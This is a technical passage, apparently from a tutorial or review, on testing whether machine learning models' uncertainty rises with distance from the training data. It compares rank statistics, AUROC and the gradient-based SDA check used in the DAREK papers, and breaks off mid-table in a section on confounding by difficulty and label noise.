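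Spearman = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1))

In the example, four inputs are one rank out of place, so the sum is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/210 = 0.886.

Rank correlation suits a distance test because a distance-aware model's uncertainty must rise with distance but need not rise linearly. If the farthest input had an uncertainty of 60 instead of 0.6, the order would be the same, so Spearman correlation would stay at 0.886. Pearson correlation would fall from 0.886 to 0.658, although the model would be no less distance-aware.

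Kendall's tau compares inputs two at a time. A pair is concordant if the farther input has the higher uncertainty and discordant if it has the lower one. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

tau = (C − D) / (number of pairs)

Six inputs form 15 pairs. Two pairs are discordant (distances 2 and 3, and distances 4 and 5) and the other 13 are concordant, so tau is (13 − 2)/15 = 0.733.

The concordance index is the share of concordant pairs, here 13/15 = 0.867. Random uncertainties score 0.5 on average. The index comes from survival analysis, where it measures how often a model assigns the higher risk to the patient who dies or relapses first. *The C-index Multiverse* (Sierra, McLean and colleagues, 2025) reviews its many versions.

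Without ties, every pair is either concordant or discordant. If c is the concordance index, the discordant share is 1 − c, so

tau = c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1, which gives c = (tau + 1)/2

*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) derives the same relation for pairs of confidence and loss. Tau is easily misread as the share of pairs in the right order. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which uses tau to compare short rankings of models, interprets a value of 0.8 as agreement on 80 percent of pairs, but the formula gives 90 percent.

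Spearman correlation and tau also weigh mistakes differently. If the six uncertainties were 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, there would still be two discordant pairs, so tau and the concordance index would not change. But Spearman correlation would drop to 0.829, because the nearest input would be two ranks out of place and squaring the rank differences gives large ones more weight.

The near-versus-far AUROC divides the test inputs into a near and a far group and compares them as the wine experiment compared white and red wines:

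AUROC = (near-far pairs in which the far input has the higher uncertainty) / (number of near-far pairs)

The AUROC is the concordance index for a distance with only two levels, near and far. Inputs in the same group have the same distance, so only pairs of one near and one far input count. If the inputs at distances 1 to 3 are near and those at 4 to 6 are far, there are nine such pairs. The far input has the higher uncertainty in all nine, so the AUROC is a perfect 1.0.

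### What the AUROC hides

The AUROC is perfect because it uses only the 9 of 15 pairs that span the two groups. Both discordant pairs, in which uncertainty falls as distance rises, are within a group.

AUROC can miss much worse ordering than this. Reversing the order within each group gives uncertainties of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Uncertainty now falls at four of the five steps away from the data, but the AUROC is still 1.0. The concordance index drops to 0.6, tau to 0.2 and Spearman correlation to 0.543.

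The AUROC also depends on where the tester sets the boundary between near and far. With the original uncertainties and a boundary between distances 2 and 3, one of the two discordant pairs has one member in each group, and the AUROC becomes 7/8 = 0.875.

The perfect AUROC is the weakest evidence in this example. If the six uncertainties were in random order, the AUROC would be 1.0 in one test out of 20, while the Spearman correlation would reach 0.886 in only one out of 60.

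A two-group comparison is enough for some purposes. If an operator only wants to send unfamiliar inputs to a human, uncertainty has to separate them from familiar ones, and the order within each group matters less. But testers often use held-out data from the training source as the near group and an unrelated data set as the far group. Such a test has few or no inputs at intermediate distances, so it can't show whether uncertainty rises gradually or jumps.

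### A concordance index based on distance

The concordance index is less common than the AUROC in this field. Pignet, Regniez and Klein (2025) suggested a version based on distance in an appendix to *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring*, which is mainly about ranking inputs by how likely a classifier is to be wrong. Their version is for testers who want to check for unfamiliar inputs but have no out-of-distribution data. The tester computes the distance from each test input to the nearest other test input, then checks how often the more isolated input of a pair has the higher uncertainty.

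This version doesn't need the training data, but it measures how unusual an input is within the test set. Suppose a test set includes 500 X-rays from a new type of scanner. Each one has close neighbors among the other 499, so all of them count as near, even if nothing like them was in the training data. Measuring the distance to the nearest training input solves this problem and gives the concordance index defined above.

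Pignet and colleagues add that the distance should reflect the geometry of the data, since otherwise the problems of high-dimensional distances return. They also warn that their theorems about error-based scores do not carry over to a distance-based index. They proved that the error-based scores are highest when the uncertainty ranks inputs by a meaningful quantity, such as the probability of a wrong prediction. A distance-based index is highest for any uncertainty that increases with the chosen distance, including the distance itself. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that the distance is meaningful or that the uncertainty is useful.

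### What rank statistics ignore

A model with uncertainties of 0.501, 0.503, 0.502, 0.505, 0.504 and 0.506 gets exactly the same rank statistics as the example model. Its uncertainty rises by about 1 percent from the nearest input to the farthest, which no user would notice, while the example model's rises sixfold.

More generally, any rescaling that keeps the order of the uncertainties leaves these scores unchanged, so a tester can use either variances or standard deviations. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) makes this point about Spearman correlation, and *Value-Monotonicity Matters* (2026) proves it for the concordance index. This makes it easier to compare methods that express uncertainty in different units. But a high score is no evidence that the uncertainties are the right size, and testers need calibration measures to check that.

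Temperature scaling, a standard way to correct overconfident classifiers, can change how a model ranks inputs by confidence when there are more than two classes. It divides all class scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Pignet and colleagues used it on a two-class problem, where it changed calibration error but not the ranking. With three classes, suppose one input has scores of 10, 9 and 0, and another has 10, 8.2 and 8.2. The model's confidence in the top class is 0.73 for the first input and 0.75 for the second. After division by 2, the confidences are 0.62 and 0.55, so the order reverses. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling usually improved the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from correct ones. A tester who rescales a model with more than two classes should therefore rerun the distance test.

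A tester can show how much uncertainty rises by dividing the average uncertainty of the farthest inputs by that of the nearest. With three inputs in each group, this ratio is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the original model and 1.006 for the model whose uncertainty is nearly flat.

### Ties and saturation

Ties are common in distance tests because many models' uncertainty levels off far from the data. For the Gaussian process with one training point at 0, the variance at distances 1 to 6 rounds to 0.632, 0.982, 1.000, 1.000, 1.000 and 1.000. The exact values keep rising, but at distance 5 the variance is only about 10⁻¹¹ below 1, so it rounds to exactly 1 in the 32-bit arithmetic common in machine learning.

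With the rounded values, 9 of the 15 pairs are concordant and 6 are tied. The score then depends on what the statistic does with ties:

| Statistic | Treatment of tied uncertainties | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Concordance index | Leave them out | 1.00 |
| Concordance index | Count each as half | 0.80 |
| Concordance index | Count each as wrong | 0.60 |
| Kendall's tau, basic form | Add nothing to C or D | 0.60 |
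| Kendall's tau-b | Adjust the denominator | 0.77 |
| Spearman correlation | Give tied values their average rank | 0.85 |

Leaving ties out can inflate the index. If a model gave 999 of 1,000 test inputs the same uncertainty and the farthest one a slightly higher value, every untied pair would be concordant, giving a perfect index of 1.0. Counting ties as half gives 0.501, which correctly reflects how few pairs the model can rank. Half credit is also the average result of breaking ties at random, so tiny numerical differences between saturated values do not change the expected score.

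Software may not handle ties the way a tester expects. Sierra and colleagues found that R and Python packages for the same version of the concordance index can return different values, partly because they treat ties differently, and that their documentation often lacks the necessary detail. Researchers could also pick whichever version favors their method. The tie rule therefore belongs in the report of any distance test.

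Even with half credit, saturation can make a good model look poor. Suppose a share s of the test inputs lies in the flat region, where the order of the uncertainties is random, and all other pairs are concordant. Two random inputs both lie in the flat region with probability s², and half of those pairs are in the wrong order, so

concordance index = 1 − s²/2

If half the inputs are in the flat region, the index is 0.875. If 90 percent are, the index falls to 0.595, not far above chance, even though the model is distance-aware by construction. A low score on very distant inputs can therefore mean either that the uncertainty has saturated or that the model is equally confident everywhere. To tell these apart, the tester needs to check how high the uncertainty is and look at inputs near the edge of the training data. A separate score for inputs within a certain distance helps, provided the tester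 fixes that distance before seeing the uncertainties.

### Distances that come in levels

When testers blur or distort inputs in steps, many inputs share the same distance level. Suppose there are five levels with equally many inputs, and every input at a higher level has a higher uncertainty than every input at a lower one. The concordance index is then 1.0, because it leaves out pairs at the same level, but Spearman correlation reaches only about 0.98, tau-b 0.89 and the basic form of tau 0.80. These three maximums change with the number of levels, so scores on these measures are not directly comparable between tests with different numbers of levels.

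In *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, Chung, Song and colleagues (2026) compared rank statistics for this kind of test. They studied language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, and altered the prompts by increasing amounts. In one test, they moved multiple-choice questions away from familiar text by rephrasing them and then adding more and more stray characters.

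To choose a statistic, they simulated pairs of variables with a known correlation. They cut one variable into ordered levels of equal size, like degrees of perturbation, and applied curved functions such as the exponential, which preserve order, to the other. They computed Pearson correlation, Spearman correlation, tau-b and three other statistics that treat ties in different ways. Spearman correlation followed the known correlation most closely and had the lowest variance, so they used it for their benchmark.

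This result supports using Spearman correlation for tests with levels, but the comparison favored it because the known correlation was a Pearson correlation, which is on almost the same scale. For two normally distributed variables with a Pearson correlation of 0.5, before any division into levels, Spearman correlation is 0.48 and tau is 0.33. The lower tau is also correct, and it means that two thirds of the pairs are concordant.

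The study also shows that the desirable score depends on the type of uncertainty being measured. On the increasingly unfamiliar questions, the total entropy of three sizes of the language model Llama 2 had Spearman correlations of only 0.21, 0.12 and 0.08 with the degree of perturbation. Chung and colleagues counted values close to zero as good in this test because their own method estimates aleatoric uncertainty, which should not rise just because a question is unfamiliar. The same values would be poor for a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

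### How the choice of test inputs changes the score

The same model can get very different scores depending on the range of its test inputs. In *Uncertain of uncertainties*, Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to predict y = x³ from 50,000 noisy examples with x between −4 and 4, then tested it on two sets of 1,000 inputs. The Spearman correlation between the model's uncertainty and its error was 0.05 on inputs between −4 and 4, and 0.65 on inputs between −6 and 6, a third of which lay outside the training range.

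The narrow test set explains only part of the low score. Rasmussen and colleagues also calculated the correlation expected if the uncertainties were right, by drawing simulated errors from the model's predicted error distributions. This gave 0.65 for the wide range, the same as the observed value, and 0.27 for the narrow one. Narrowing the range would therefore have lowered the score even with correct uncertainties. The score fell further, to 0.05, because the model overestimated its uncertainty near the border of the training range.

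Their test compared uncertainty with error. Each error is a single random draw, so even perfect uncertainties don't predict which errors will be large. In another of their simulations, ten errors with steadily increasing standard deviations had a Spearman correlation of only 0.56 with those standard deviations. Distance isn't random in this way, so an uncertainty that rose with distance and depended on nothing else would have a correlation of 1.0 with it over any range.

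The correlation between distance and uncertainty depends on the range of distances tested, because real uncertainties also vary with other things, such as direction and noise. Suppose uncertainty equals distance plus random variation with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the test distances are spread evenly from 0 to 4, the Pearson correlation is 0.97. For distances from 0 to 1 it is 0.69, and from 0 to 0.25 it is 0.23. Spearman correlations are similar. Uncertainty rises equally steeply in all three tests, but over a short range the random variation largely determines which points have higher uncertainty.

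The toy model is an extreme case. With 50,000 training inputs between −4 and 4, a test input in that range is on average about 0.0001 from the nearest one. The order of such inputs by distance is almost arbitrary, so even an excellent model would have a concordance index near 0.5 on the narrow test set. On the wide set, two thirds of the inputs would still have an arbitrary order. If uncertainty always rose with distance outside the training range, the concordance index would be 1 − (2/3)²/2 = 0.78, by the formula for random order within a share of the inputs.

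The concordance index and the Spearman correlation depend on the mix of distances in the test set as well as their range. Suppose a model gives low uncertainties to all near inputs and high ones to all far inputs, but ranks the inputs within each group at random. If a share p of a large test set is far, the concordance index is 1/2 + p(1 − p) and the Spearman correlation is 3p(1 − p).

| Share of far inputs | AUROC | Concordance index | Spearman correlation |
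|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 percent | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| 1 percent | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.03 |

The main advantage of the AUROC is that it does not depend on the sizes of the near and far groups. The other scores fall toward chance as far inputs become rare, even if the model treats near and far inputs exactly as before. A random sample of everyday inputs would usually contain few far ones, so these scores would be low even for a model that separates the two groups perfectly.

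Sampling evenly over distance removes much of this effect. The tester divides the range of distances into intervals of equal width, for instance ten, and takes the same number of inputs from each. Scores for different data sets then no longer depend on how many far inputs each one contains. They still depend on the range, so the tester should report it, ideally in multiples of the typical distance between a training point and its nearest neighbor. An evenly sampled score does not describe the inputs that users are likely to send, so if that matters, the tester can also report a score for a random sample.

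### Sampling error

Chance also affects any score computed from a limited number of test inputs. When uncertainty and distance are unrelated, Spearman correlation has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.45 for 6 inputs, 0.10 for 100 and 0.03 for 1,000. In the six-point example, the Spearman correlation of 0.886 has an approximate 95 percent confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.99. With 600 inputs and the same correlation, the interval would be 0.87 to 0.90.

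Pairwise statistics can look more precise than they are because the pairs overlap. A test with 1,000 inputs has 499,500 pairs, and one unusual input affects 999 of them. If uncertainty and distance are unrelated, treating the pairs as independent makes the standard error of the concordance index about 15 times too small.

The bootstrap avoids this mistake. It draws n inputs at random from the n test inputs, allowing repeats, and recomputes the score. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the scores form a confidence interval. If several inputs come from one source, such as ten crops of the same photograph, the tester should resample whole photographs instead of single crops. To compare two models, the tester should compute both scores on each resample and find an interval for their difference, since both models face the same unusual inputs. Pignet and colleagues warn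 against ignoring the randomness of small samples and note that existing significance tests for the AUROC and the concordance index also work for their error-based versions.

These intervals account only for variation from the choice of test inputs. Retraining the same network from a different random start can also change its score, so a claim about a method, rather than one trained model, requires several training runs.

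### The binned trend curve

Unlike a single number, a binned trend curve shows how much uncertainty rises with distance, where the rise happens and whether it levels off. To draw it, the tester sorts the test inputs by distance, divides them into bins and plots the average uncertainty in each bin, with a confidence interval. If the curve levels off, the flat part explains a low score on distant inputs.

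Averaging within bins hides variation between individual inputs. In the six-point example, three bins of two inputs have averages of 0.20, 0.35 and 0.50, which rise steadily even though uncertainty falls twice from one input to the next. A correlation computed from these averages would be 1.0. Averaging had the same effect in Rasmussen and colleagues' simulation with ten standard deviations, where the Spearman correlation rose from 0.56 with one error for each standard deviation to 1.0 with the average of 100 errors for each. The tester should therefore compute the score from individual inputs and use the curve to interpret it. A rising curve also doesn't show that uncertainty rises in every direction, so Ataei and colleagues check uncertainty point by point. Lower accuracy on far inputs may account for some of the rise.

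The curve is most useful when a model fails only on the farthest inputs. Suppose that among 100 test inputs, uncertainty rises steadily over the nearest 95, but the farthest 5 have the lowest uncertainties. Of the 4,950 pairs of inputs, only the 475 that combine one of these 5 with one of the other 95 are discordant, so the concordance index is 0.90. The AUROC for the nearer half against the farther half is also 0.90. Both scores look good, yet the model is most confident where it has the least data. A curve with 20 bins of five inputs would reveal this failure, because uncertainty would drop from its highest level in the second-to-last bin to its lowest in the last.

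## Can the rise be checked point by point with gradients?

Rank statistics compare test inputs with each other, so they don't show how uncertainty changes around any single input. Sampled distance-awareness (SDA), which Ataei and colleagues introduced along with their spline network DAREK, uses gradients to check this at each test point. SDA is the share of test points at which uncertainty would not fall after a tiny step directly away from the nearest reference point.

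### From the definition to a score

Let u(x) be the model's uncertainty and d(x) the distance from x to the nearest reference point. The gradient ∇u(x) lists how fast u changes along each coordinate, and it points in the direction in which u rises fastest. The gradient ∇d(x) does the same for distance. If uncertainty never falls as distance grows, the two gradients never oppose each other:

∇u(x) · ∇d(x) ≥ 0 for every x

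The dot product is positive when the angle between the gradients is less than 90 degrees and negative when it is more.

Euclidean distance grows fastest along the line that leads straight away from the nearest reference point τ*, so ∇d(x) = (x − τ*)/‖x − τ*‖. Dividing by the length doesn't affect the sign, so the condition becomes

∇u(x) · (x − τ*) ≥ 0

Suppose the nearest reference point is (1, 0) and the test point is (3, 1), so x − τ* is (2, 1). If the gradient of the uncertainty is (1, −1), the dot product is 2 − 1 = 1 and the point passes. If the gradient is (−1, 1), the dot product is −2 + 1 = −1 and the point fails.

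Nobody can check every x, so Ataei and colleagues replace "every" with a sample:

SDA = (test points with ∇u(x) · (x − τ*) ≥ 0) / (all test points)

If the full condition held everywhere, each reference point would have the lowest uncertainty in its cell, the set of points that are closer to it than to any other reference point. The straight line from a reference point to any point in its cell stays inside the cell, so uncertainty could never fall along that line. The condition doesn't compare uncertainty between cells.

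SDA takes little computation, because the software that trains neural networks already calculates gradients. It also needs no out-of-distribution data and no division into near and far groups.

### Results on face detection

DAREK's curves join at knots, which are a small subset of the training inputs. Its error bound depends on the distances to these knots, so Ataei and colleagues used the knots as reference points.

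In their largest experiment, models predicted the box around each face in photographs of celebrities, with 8,000 images for training and 1,000 for testing. The researchers reduced every image to between 2 and 200 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They applied PCA either to the pixels or to features from ResNet-18, an image-recognition network. The table gives SDA in percent for three of the seven input sizes.

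| Method | Pixels: 2 | 20 | 100 | ResNet-18: 2 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAREK, one layer | 67.6 | 96.7 | 95.2 | 70.4 | 89.2 | 83.7 |
| DAREK, two layers | 67.7 | 97.2 | 95.0 | 69.1 | 91.8 | 88.2 |
| Ensemble, one layer | 57.1 | 56.3 | 43.1 | 56.6 | 57.7 | 46.8 |
| Ensemble, two layers | 52.7 | 53.0 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 56.2 | 55.0 |
| Exact Gaussian process | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 54.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
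| Sparse Gaussian process | 97.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 72.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The exact Gaussian process used only the knots as its training data. The sparse Gaussian process, an approximation, learned from the training images but summarized them at the knots.

A gradient that points in a random direction passes half the time, because reversing it turns every pass into a failure. The ensembles score close to 50 percent, with no consistent trend. The score for the one-layer ensemble on 100 ResNet-18 features is uncertain, because the paper reports 46.8 percent in its main results and 22.2 percent in its appendix.

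### Why a Gaussian process scored 54 percent

Surprisingly, the exact Gaussian process scores only 54.2 percent on two ResNet-18 features. Ataei and colleagues attribute the near-perfect scores of Gaussian processes to their kernel, but they don't explain this exception.

A likely cause is that neighboring observations together reduce the variance between them. Suppose a Gaussian process with a length scale of 2 observes outcomes at 0 and 1, each with a noise variance of 0.1. Its variance is 0.074 at both observations but only 0.052 halfway between them, because both measurements are informative about the midpoint. Every point between the observations therefore fails the test. The lower variance there is correct, so the failures occur because the test considers only the observation nearest to each point.

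With only two features, many knots can lie close together compared with the length scale. The variance then forms one smooth basin over the whole group. A step away from the nearest knot leads toward the middle of the basin about as often as away from it, which would give a score near 50 percent.

Some of the perfect scores may also mean little. The sparse Gaussian process had the same prediction error (0.137) and the same overlap between predicted and true boxes (0.447) in all 12 settings with five or more features, so it probably returned almost the same box for every image. A Gaussian process does this when its inputs are many length scales from everything it has stored, and its variance is then also flat. Its error and overlap differed from those values only with two features, and its SDA fell below 100 percent only there.

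A point where the uncertainty is flat passes the check, because the gradient there is zero and zero satisfies the inequality. A model that returned the same uncertainty for every input would therefore score 100 percent.

Rounding makes a zero gradient more likely when there are many features. Two random points with 100 independent features, each with a variance of 1, are about 14 apart. With a length scale of 1, the squared correlation between them is e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The Gaussian process would be distance-aware in theory, but it would pass the test because its computed gradient is zero, as a constant's is.

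### Why high scores come easily with many features

A model can score almost 100 percent in high dimensions without using the knots at all. Take a model whose uncertainty is the squared distance from the average training input. If that average is at 0, the gradient is 2x, and a test point passes when

x · (x − τ*) = ‖x‖² − x · τ* ≥ 0

Suppose the test point and a single knot are independent draws from a standard Gaussian distribution in D dimensions. The left side then has a mean of D and a standard deviation of √(3D). With D = 2, the model passes at 85 percent of points. With D = 100, the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 17, so the model passes at practically all points. Using the nearest of 15 knots instead of a single knot barely changes the result for 100 dimensions. Dependence between real features weakens the effect, but when there are many features, moving away from one knot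 usually still means moving away from the whole data set.

A similar effect probably explains much of DAREK's improvement between 2 and 20 features. In a later version of the face experiment, each spline had 15 knots. A new value falls outside the range of 15 random values one time in eight, and DAREK's bound rises as the value moves farther outside that range. If the features were independent, 23 percent of images would have at least one such value with 2 features, and 93 percent would with 20. The steep terms from these values would tend to dominate the sum. An increase in SDA with the number of features is therefore weak evidence that the uncertainty follows the knots more closely.

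### Fictitious knots

DAREK's score stays below 100 percent partly because of its fictitious knots, which Ataei and colleagues identified in September 2026. For the simplest spline, which joins neighboring knots τ₁ and τ₂ with a straight line, the error bound is

u(x) = (L/2) × |x − τ₁| × |x − τ₂|

where L limits how fast the slope of the true function can change. The bound is zero at both knots and highest midway between them, as it should be.

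With two coordinates, DAREK adds the two bounds together. For L = 1 and the earlier example of knots at (−1, 0) and (1, 2), the sum is

u(x₁, x₂) = ½|x₁ + 1||x₁ − 1| + ½|x₂||x₂ − 2|

The bound is 1 at (0, 1), midway between the knots. It is zero at the fictitious knot (−1, 2), although this point is 2 away from the nearest real knot and the midpoint is only 1.41 away. The bound is also zero at the other fictitious knot, (1, 0), which is just as far from the real knots. Applying the inequality to the whole square between the knots gives an SDA of 64 percent, with all the failures around these two corners.

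With m knots in n dimensions, the bound on the interpolation error is zero at a grid of mⁿ points. Only m of these points are real knots, so the share that are not grows quickly with n. With 15 knots and 100 features, the grid has about 10¹¹⁸ points.

The fault is far more widespread in 100 dimensions than in two, but SDA does not reflect this. DAREK scored about 96 percent with 15 knots on 100 pixel-based features, higher than its score with five knots in two dimensions. A test image almost never matches a fictitious knot in all 100 coordinates at once.

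Points can fail the check even with one coordinate. DAREK normally uses cubic curves, whose bound depends on four nearby knots. For knots at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the bound is proportional to |x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)|, and between 0 and 1 it peaks at about x = 0.38. Points between 0.38 and 0.5 are nearest to the knot at 0, but the bound falls as x moves away from that knot, so about 12 percent of the points between 0 and 1 fail.

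Ataei and colleagues prove that this bound is distance-aware, but their proof uses a special distance that switches from one knot to the other where the bound peaks. Any uncertainty with a single peak between neighboring knots would satisfy that definition. SDA switches at the midpoint instead, so a method proven distance-aware can still score below 100 percent.

### The drainage correction

To remove the low uncertainty around fictitious knots, Ataei and colleagues add a second estimate that rises in a straight line from the nearest real knot:

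drainage(x) = (η/Δ) × ‖x − τ*‖

Here η sets the steepness, and Δ is the distance from the real knot to its nearest neighbor on the grid. They keep DAREK's original bound inside a small box around each real knot, where every coordinate is within ε of the knot's. Everywhere else, they use the larger of the two estimates. They call this drainage because following falling uncertainty, like water running downhill, now leads to a real knot instead of a fictitious one.

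The correction never lowers the original bound, so the true value stays inside the stated range wherever it was inside before. The correction also leaves the network's predictions unchanged.

For the main test in two dimensions, the researchers drew 1,000 training points from a square with sides of length 4 and chose five of them as knots. They measured SDA at 2,000 random points in the square. They also tested the correction on 100 pixel-based features of the face images. The table gives SDA in percent.

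| Method | 2 dimensions | 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| DAREK, one layer | 84.30 | 96.27 |
| DAREK, one layer, with drainage | 99.50 | 99.85 |
| DAREK, two layers | 87.25 | 95.67 |
| DAREK, two layers, with drainage | 99.75 | 98.36 |
| Ensemble, one layer | 44.85 | 52.09 |
| Ensemble, two layers | 52.68 | 50.15 |
| Gaussian process | 100.00 | 99.55 |

A theorem guarantees that the correction restores distance awareness if the boxes are small enough and the line steep enough. The proof uses a line so steep that it exceeds the original bound everywhere outside the boxes, so the corrected uncertainty there is a multiple of the distance to the nearest knot. Ataei and colleagues state that their settings in two dimensions, η = 0.03 and ε = 0.05, meet the theorem's conditions. If so, the SDA would be exactly 100 percent, so the measured scores of 99.50 and 99.75 suggest that the conditions did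 not quite hold.

A further experiment varied the settings for five, seven and nine knots. Without drainage, SDA was 89.0, 74.3 and 77.0 percent respectively. With η = 0.1 and the smallest boxes, it was 100 percent in all three cases. The theorem's conditions are therefore stricter than necessary, and a less steep line is often enough.

These gains show that the correction works as intended, but they are weak evidence that it made the uncertainty more useful. The drainage term is a multiple of the distance that SDA uses, so adding it almost guarantees a high score. Using the distance to the nearest knot alone as the uncertainty would score 100 percent without any model. Ataei and colleagues acknowledge that the drainage term restores only the shape of the uncertainty and is not an error bound.

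A line with a justified slope would fit the purpose better, and they propose this as future work. If neither the true function nor the network can change by more than L per unit of distance, and the two agree at a knot, their difference at distance d from the knot is at most 2Ld. This bound rises with distance, though it may be much larger than the actual error.

### Five knots as references for 1,000 training points

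The comparison with ensembles depends heavily on the choice of reference points. The two-dimensional test has 1,000 training points, but SDA measures distance only from the five knots. A typical test point is about 0.06 from the nearest training point and about 0.9 from the nearest knot, ignoring the edges of the square.

The directions away from these two neighbors are almost unrelated. An ensemble whose uncertainty rose perfectly with distance from the nearest of the 1,000 training points would still score about 50 percent when judged by five knots. The real ensembles scored roughly the same. If they were trained on all 1,000 points, as the setup implies, their scores do not show whether they are distance-aware.

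The Gaussian process had an easier test. In the face experiment, the exact version was trained only on the knots, so the reference points were its entire training set. The same seems to have been true in two dimensions, because the published map shows low uncertainty around the five knots and higher uncertainty away from them. A Gaussian process trained on all 1,000 points would have low variance almost everywhere in the square, not just near the knots.

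The choice of references also affects how serious a problem the fictitious knots are in this test. A fictitious knot inside the square is far from the real knots, but it typically has a training point about 0.06 away. DAREK's network trained on such points, so its prediction there may well be reliable, which would justify low uncertainty. The fault would matter more if the training data had gaps at the fictitious knots.

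The test points also come from the same square as the training points, so the scores don't show how uncertainty behaves outside the data, which is usually why people want distance awareness.

Ensembles may still not be distance-aware. *K-DAREK* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025), a paper on a related network, lists them among the models that lack this property. But even a score near 50 percent on a fair test would not prove that an ensemble estimates epistemic uncertainty badly. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) points out that, in the Bayesian view, this uncertainty depends on which model parameters remain plausible, not on distance alone. Its example is a linear classifier, which cannot have high epistemic uncertainty far from its decision boundary.

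For that reason, the paper checks its method against a reference calculation of Bayesian uncertainty on small synthetic problems, where that calculation is feasible. This shows whether the method computes what it is supposed to. SDA measures whether the estimated uncertainty also rises with distance from the training data. A user may want this rise for safety even if the Bayesian uncertainty for a particular model does not rise.

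### What a perfect score can hide

A model can pass the gradient check at every point and still rank inputs badly. Suppose uncertainty rises with a slope of 1 around one knot and a slope of 10 around another. A point at distance 2 from the first knot has an uncertainty of 2, while a point at distance 0.5 from the second has an uncertainty of 5. The nearer point is more uncertain, but SDA is still 100 percent because it never compares points in different cells. If half the test points are in each cell, with distances spread evenly over the same range, the concordance index is only 0.78.

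The opposite can happen as well. Suppose uncertainty equals distance plus a tiny ripple:

u = d + 0.01 × sin(1000d)

The ripple never changes u by more than 0.01, so u ranks inputs almost perfectly over distances from 0 to 1. But the slope, 1 + 10 × cos(1000d), is negative at 47 percent of those distances, which gives an SDA of 53 percent. A gradient describes only an infinitely small step, so it can reflect wiggles in a network's output that no user would notice.

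SDA is also an average over test points, so it can be high even when a small region contains serious failures. Ataei and colleagues warn that uniform sampling can understate failures concentrated near fictitious knots. In their two-dimensional test, circles of radius 0.1 around all 20 fictitious knots would cover at most 4 percent of the square, so SDA could still be 96 percent if every point in those circles failed. Even with no failures among 2,000 random points, the true share of failures could be as high as 0.15 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

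In two dimensions, a map helps to find such regions. Ataei and colleagues mark where the violations occur, and the violations cluster around the fictitious knots. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* uses only maps for its three-cluster example, after rescaling each method's uncertainty to run from 0 to 1. This makes the patterns easy to compare, but a rise of 1 percent then looks the same as a tenfold rise. With more than two or three features, a map can show only slices of the space, so testers need to deliberately sample regions where they suspect violations. For DAREK, these are the areas around the grid points, whose locations are known in advance.

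### Repairs

The simplest repair is to require a strict inequality:

∇u(x) · (x − τ*) > 0

A constant uncertainty then scores 0 percent instead of 100. Counting zeros as half a pass would give it 50 percent, the same as a random direction, and would match how the concordance index usually treats ties. Neither rule helps when uncertainty is nearly flat, since even a tiny positive slope counts as a full pass.

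The size of the rise is available at almost no extra cost. Dividing the same product by the uncertainty gives

relative rise(x) = ∇u(x) · (x − τ*) / u(x)

The relative rise is the percentage by which uncertainty grows when distance grows by 1 percent. For the Gaussian process with one training point at 0, it is 1.16 at distance 1, 0.15 at distance 2, and practically zero at distance 5. All three points pass the strict test, but the relative rise shows that the variance has leveled off. Reporting the median relative rise next to SDA would separate a real increase from a negligible one.

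To avoid failures from tiny ripples, the tester can compare uncertainty at x with uncertainty a small but noticeable step farther from the data. With a step of 0.05, the rippled example passes everywhere, because uncertainty rises by at least 0.03 over each step. The tester should check that the endpoint is farther from the data, since a longer step can land near another reference point.

The reference points should include all the model's training data. In *K-DAREK*, Ataei and colleagues themselves define distance as the minimum over all training samples, although the spline knots are still only a subset. Using all the training points would make the test comparable across DAREK, ensembles and Gaussian processes. A low score for DAREK would then partly reflect the fact that it summarizes the data with a few knots, which is relevant to a user.

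Using all training points creates a new problem where the data is dense. Which point is nearest there is almost arbitrary, so a good model with smooth uncertainty may score near 50 percent. The tester can instead use the average distance to the k nearest points, whose gradient is the average of k unit vectors pointing away from them. It also makes sense to report a separate score for test points that are farther from the data than training points usually are from each other. In the two-dimensional test, that score would need test points from outside the square.

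To check whether a high score depends on the nearest reference point, the tester replaces τ* with a randomly chosen training point and recomputes SDA as a control. If the score hardly changes, uncertainty is probably rising outward from the data as a whole, as in the 100-dimensional example. That may still be useful, but it doesn't show that uncertainty rises in the gaps between clusters.

Reporting a rank statistic alongside SDA is useful because each catches problems the other misses. Low SDA with a high concordance index points to ripples in the uncertainty or to references that don't match the training data. High SDA with a low concordance index suggests that uncertainty rises at very different rates in different regions, or that it is flat and passes only because the test accepts zeros.

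## How do accuracy and label noise get mixed into a distance test?

A distance test shows whether uncertainty rises with distance, but not why. Uncertainty may rise because the model has no training data nearby, or because the far inputs are harder to predict for some other reason. Noise in the outcomes can also hide a real rise. To interpret a score, a tester therefore needs to know how hard the near and far inputs are to predict.

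### Why far inputs can have higher uncertainty

Distance can raise uncertainty directly, because a lack of nearby data increases epistemic uncertainty. A distance test should detect this effect.

Inputs far from the training data can also be harder for any model, for example when blur removes information from a photograph. A network whose uncertainty depended only on image sharpness would pass a blur test, even if it were fully confident about a sharp photograph of something entirely new.

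Difficulty can also differ between near and far inputs by accident. Suppose a medical test set contains clear and ambiguous cases in different proportions:

| | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Average uncertainty, clear cases | 1 | 2 |
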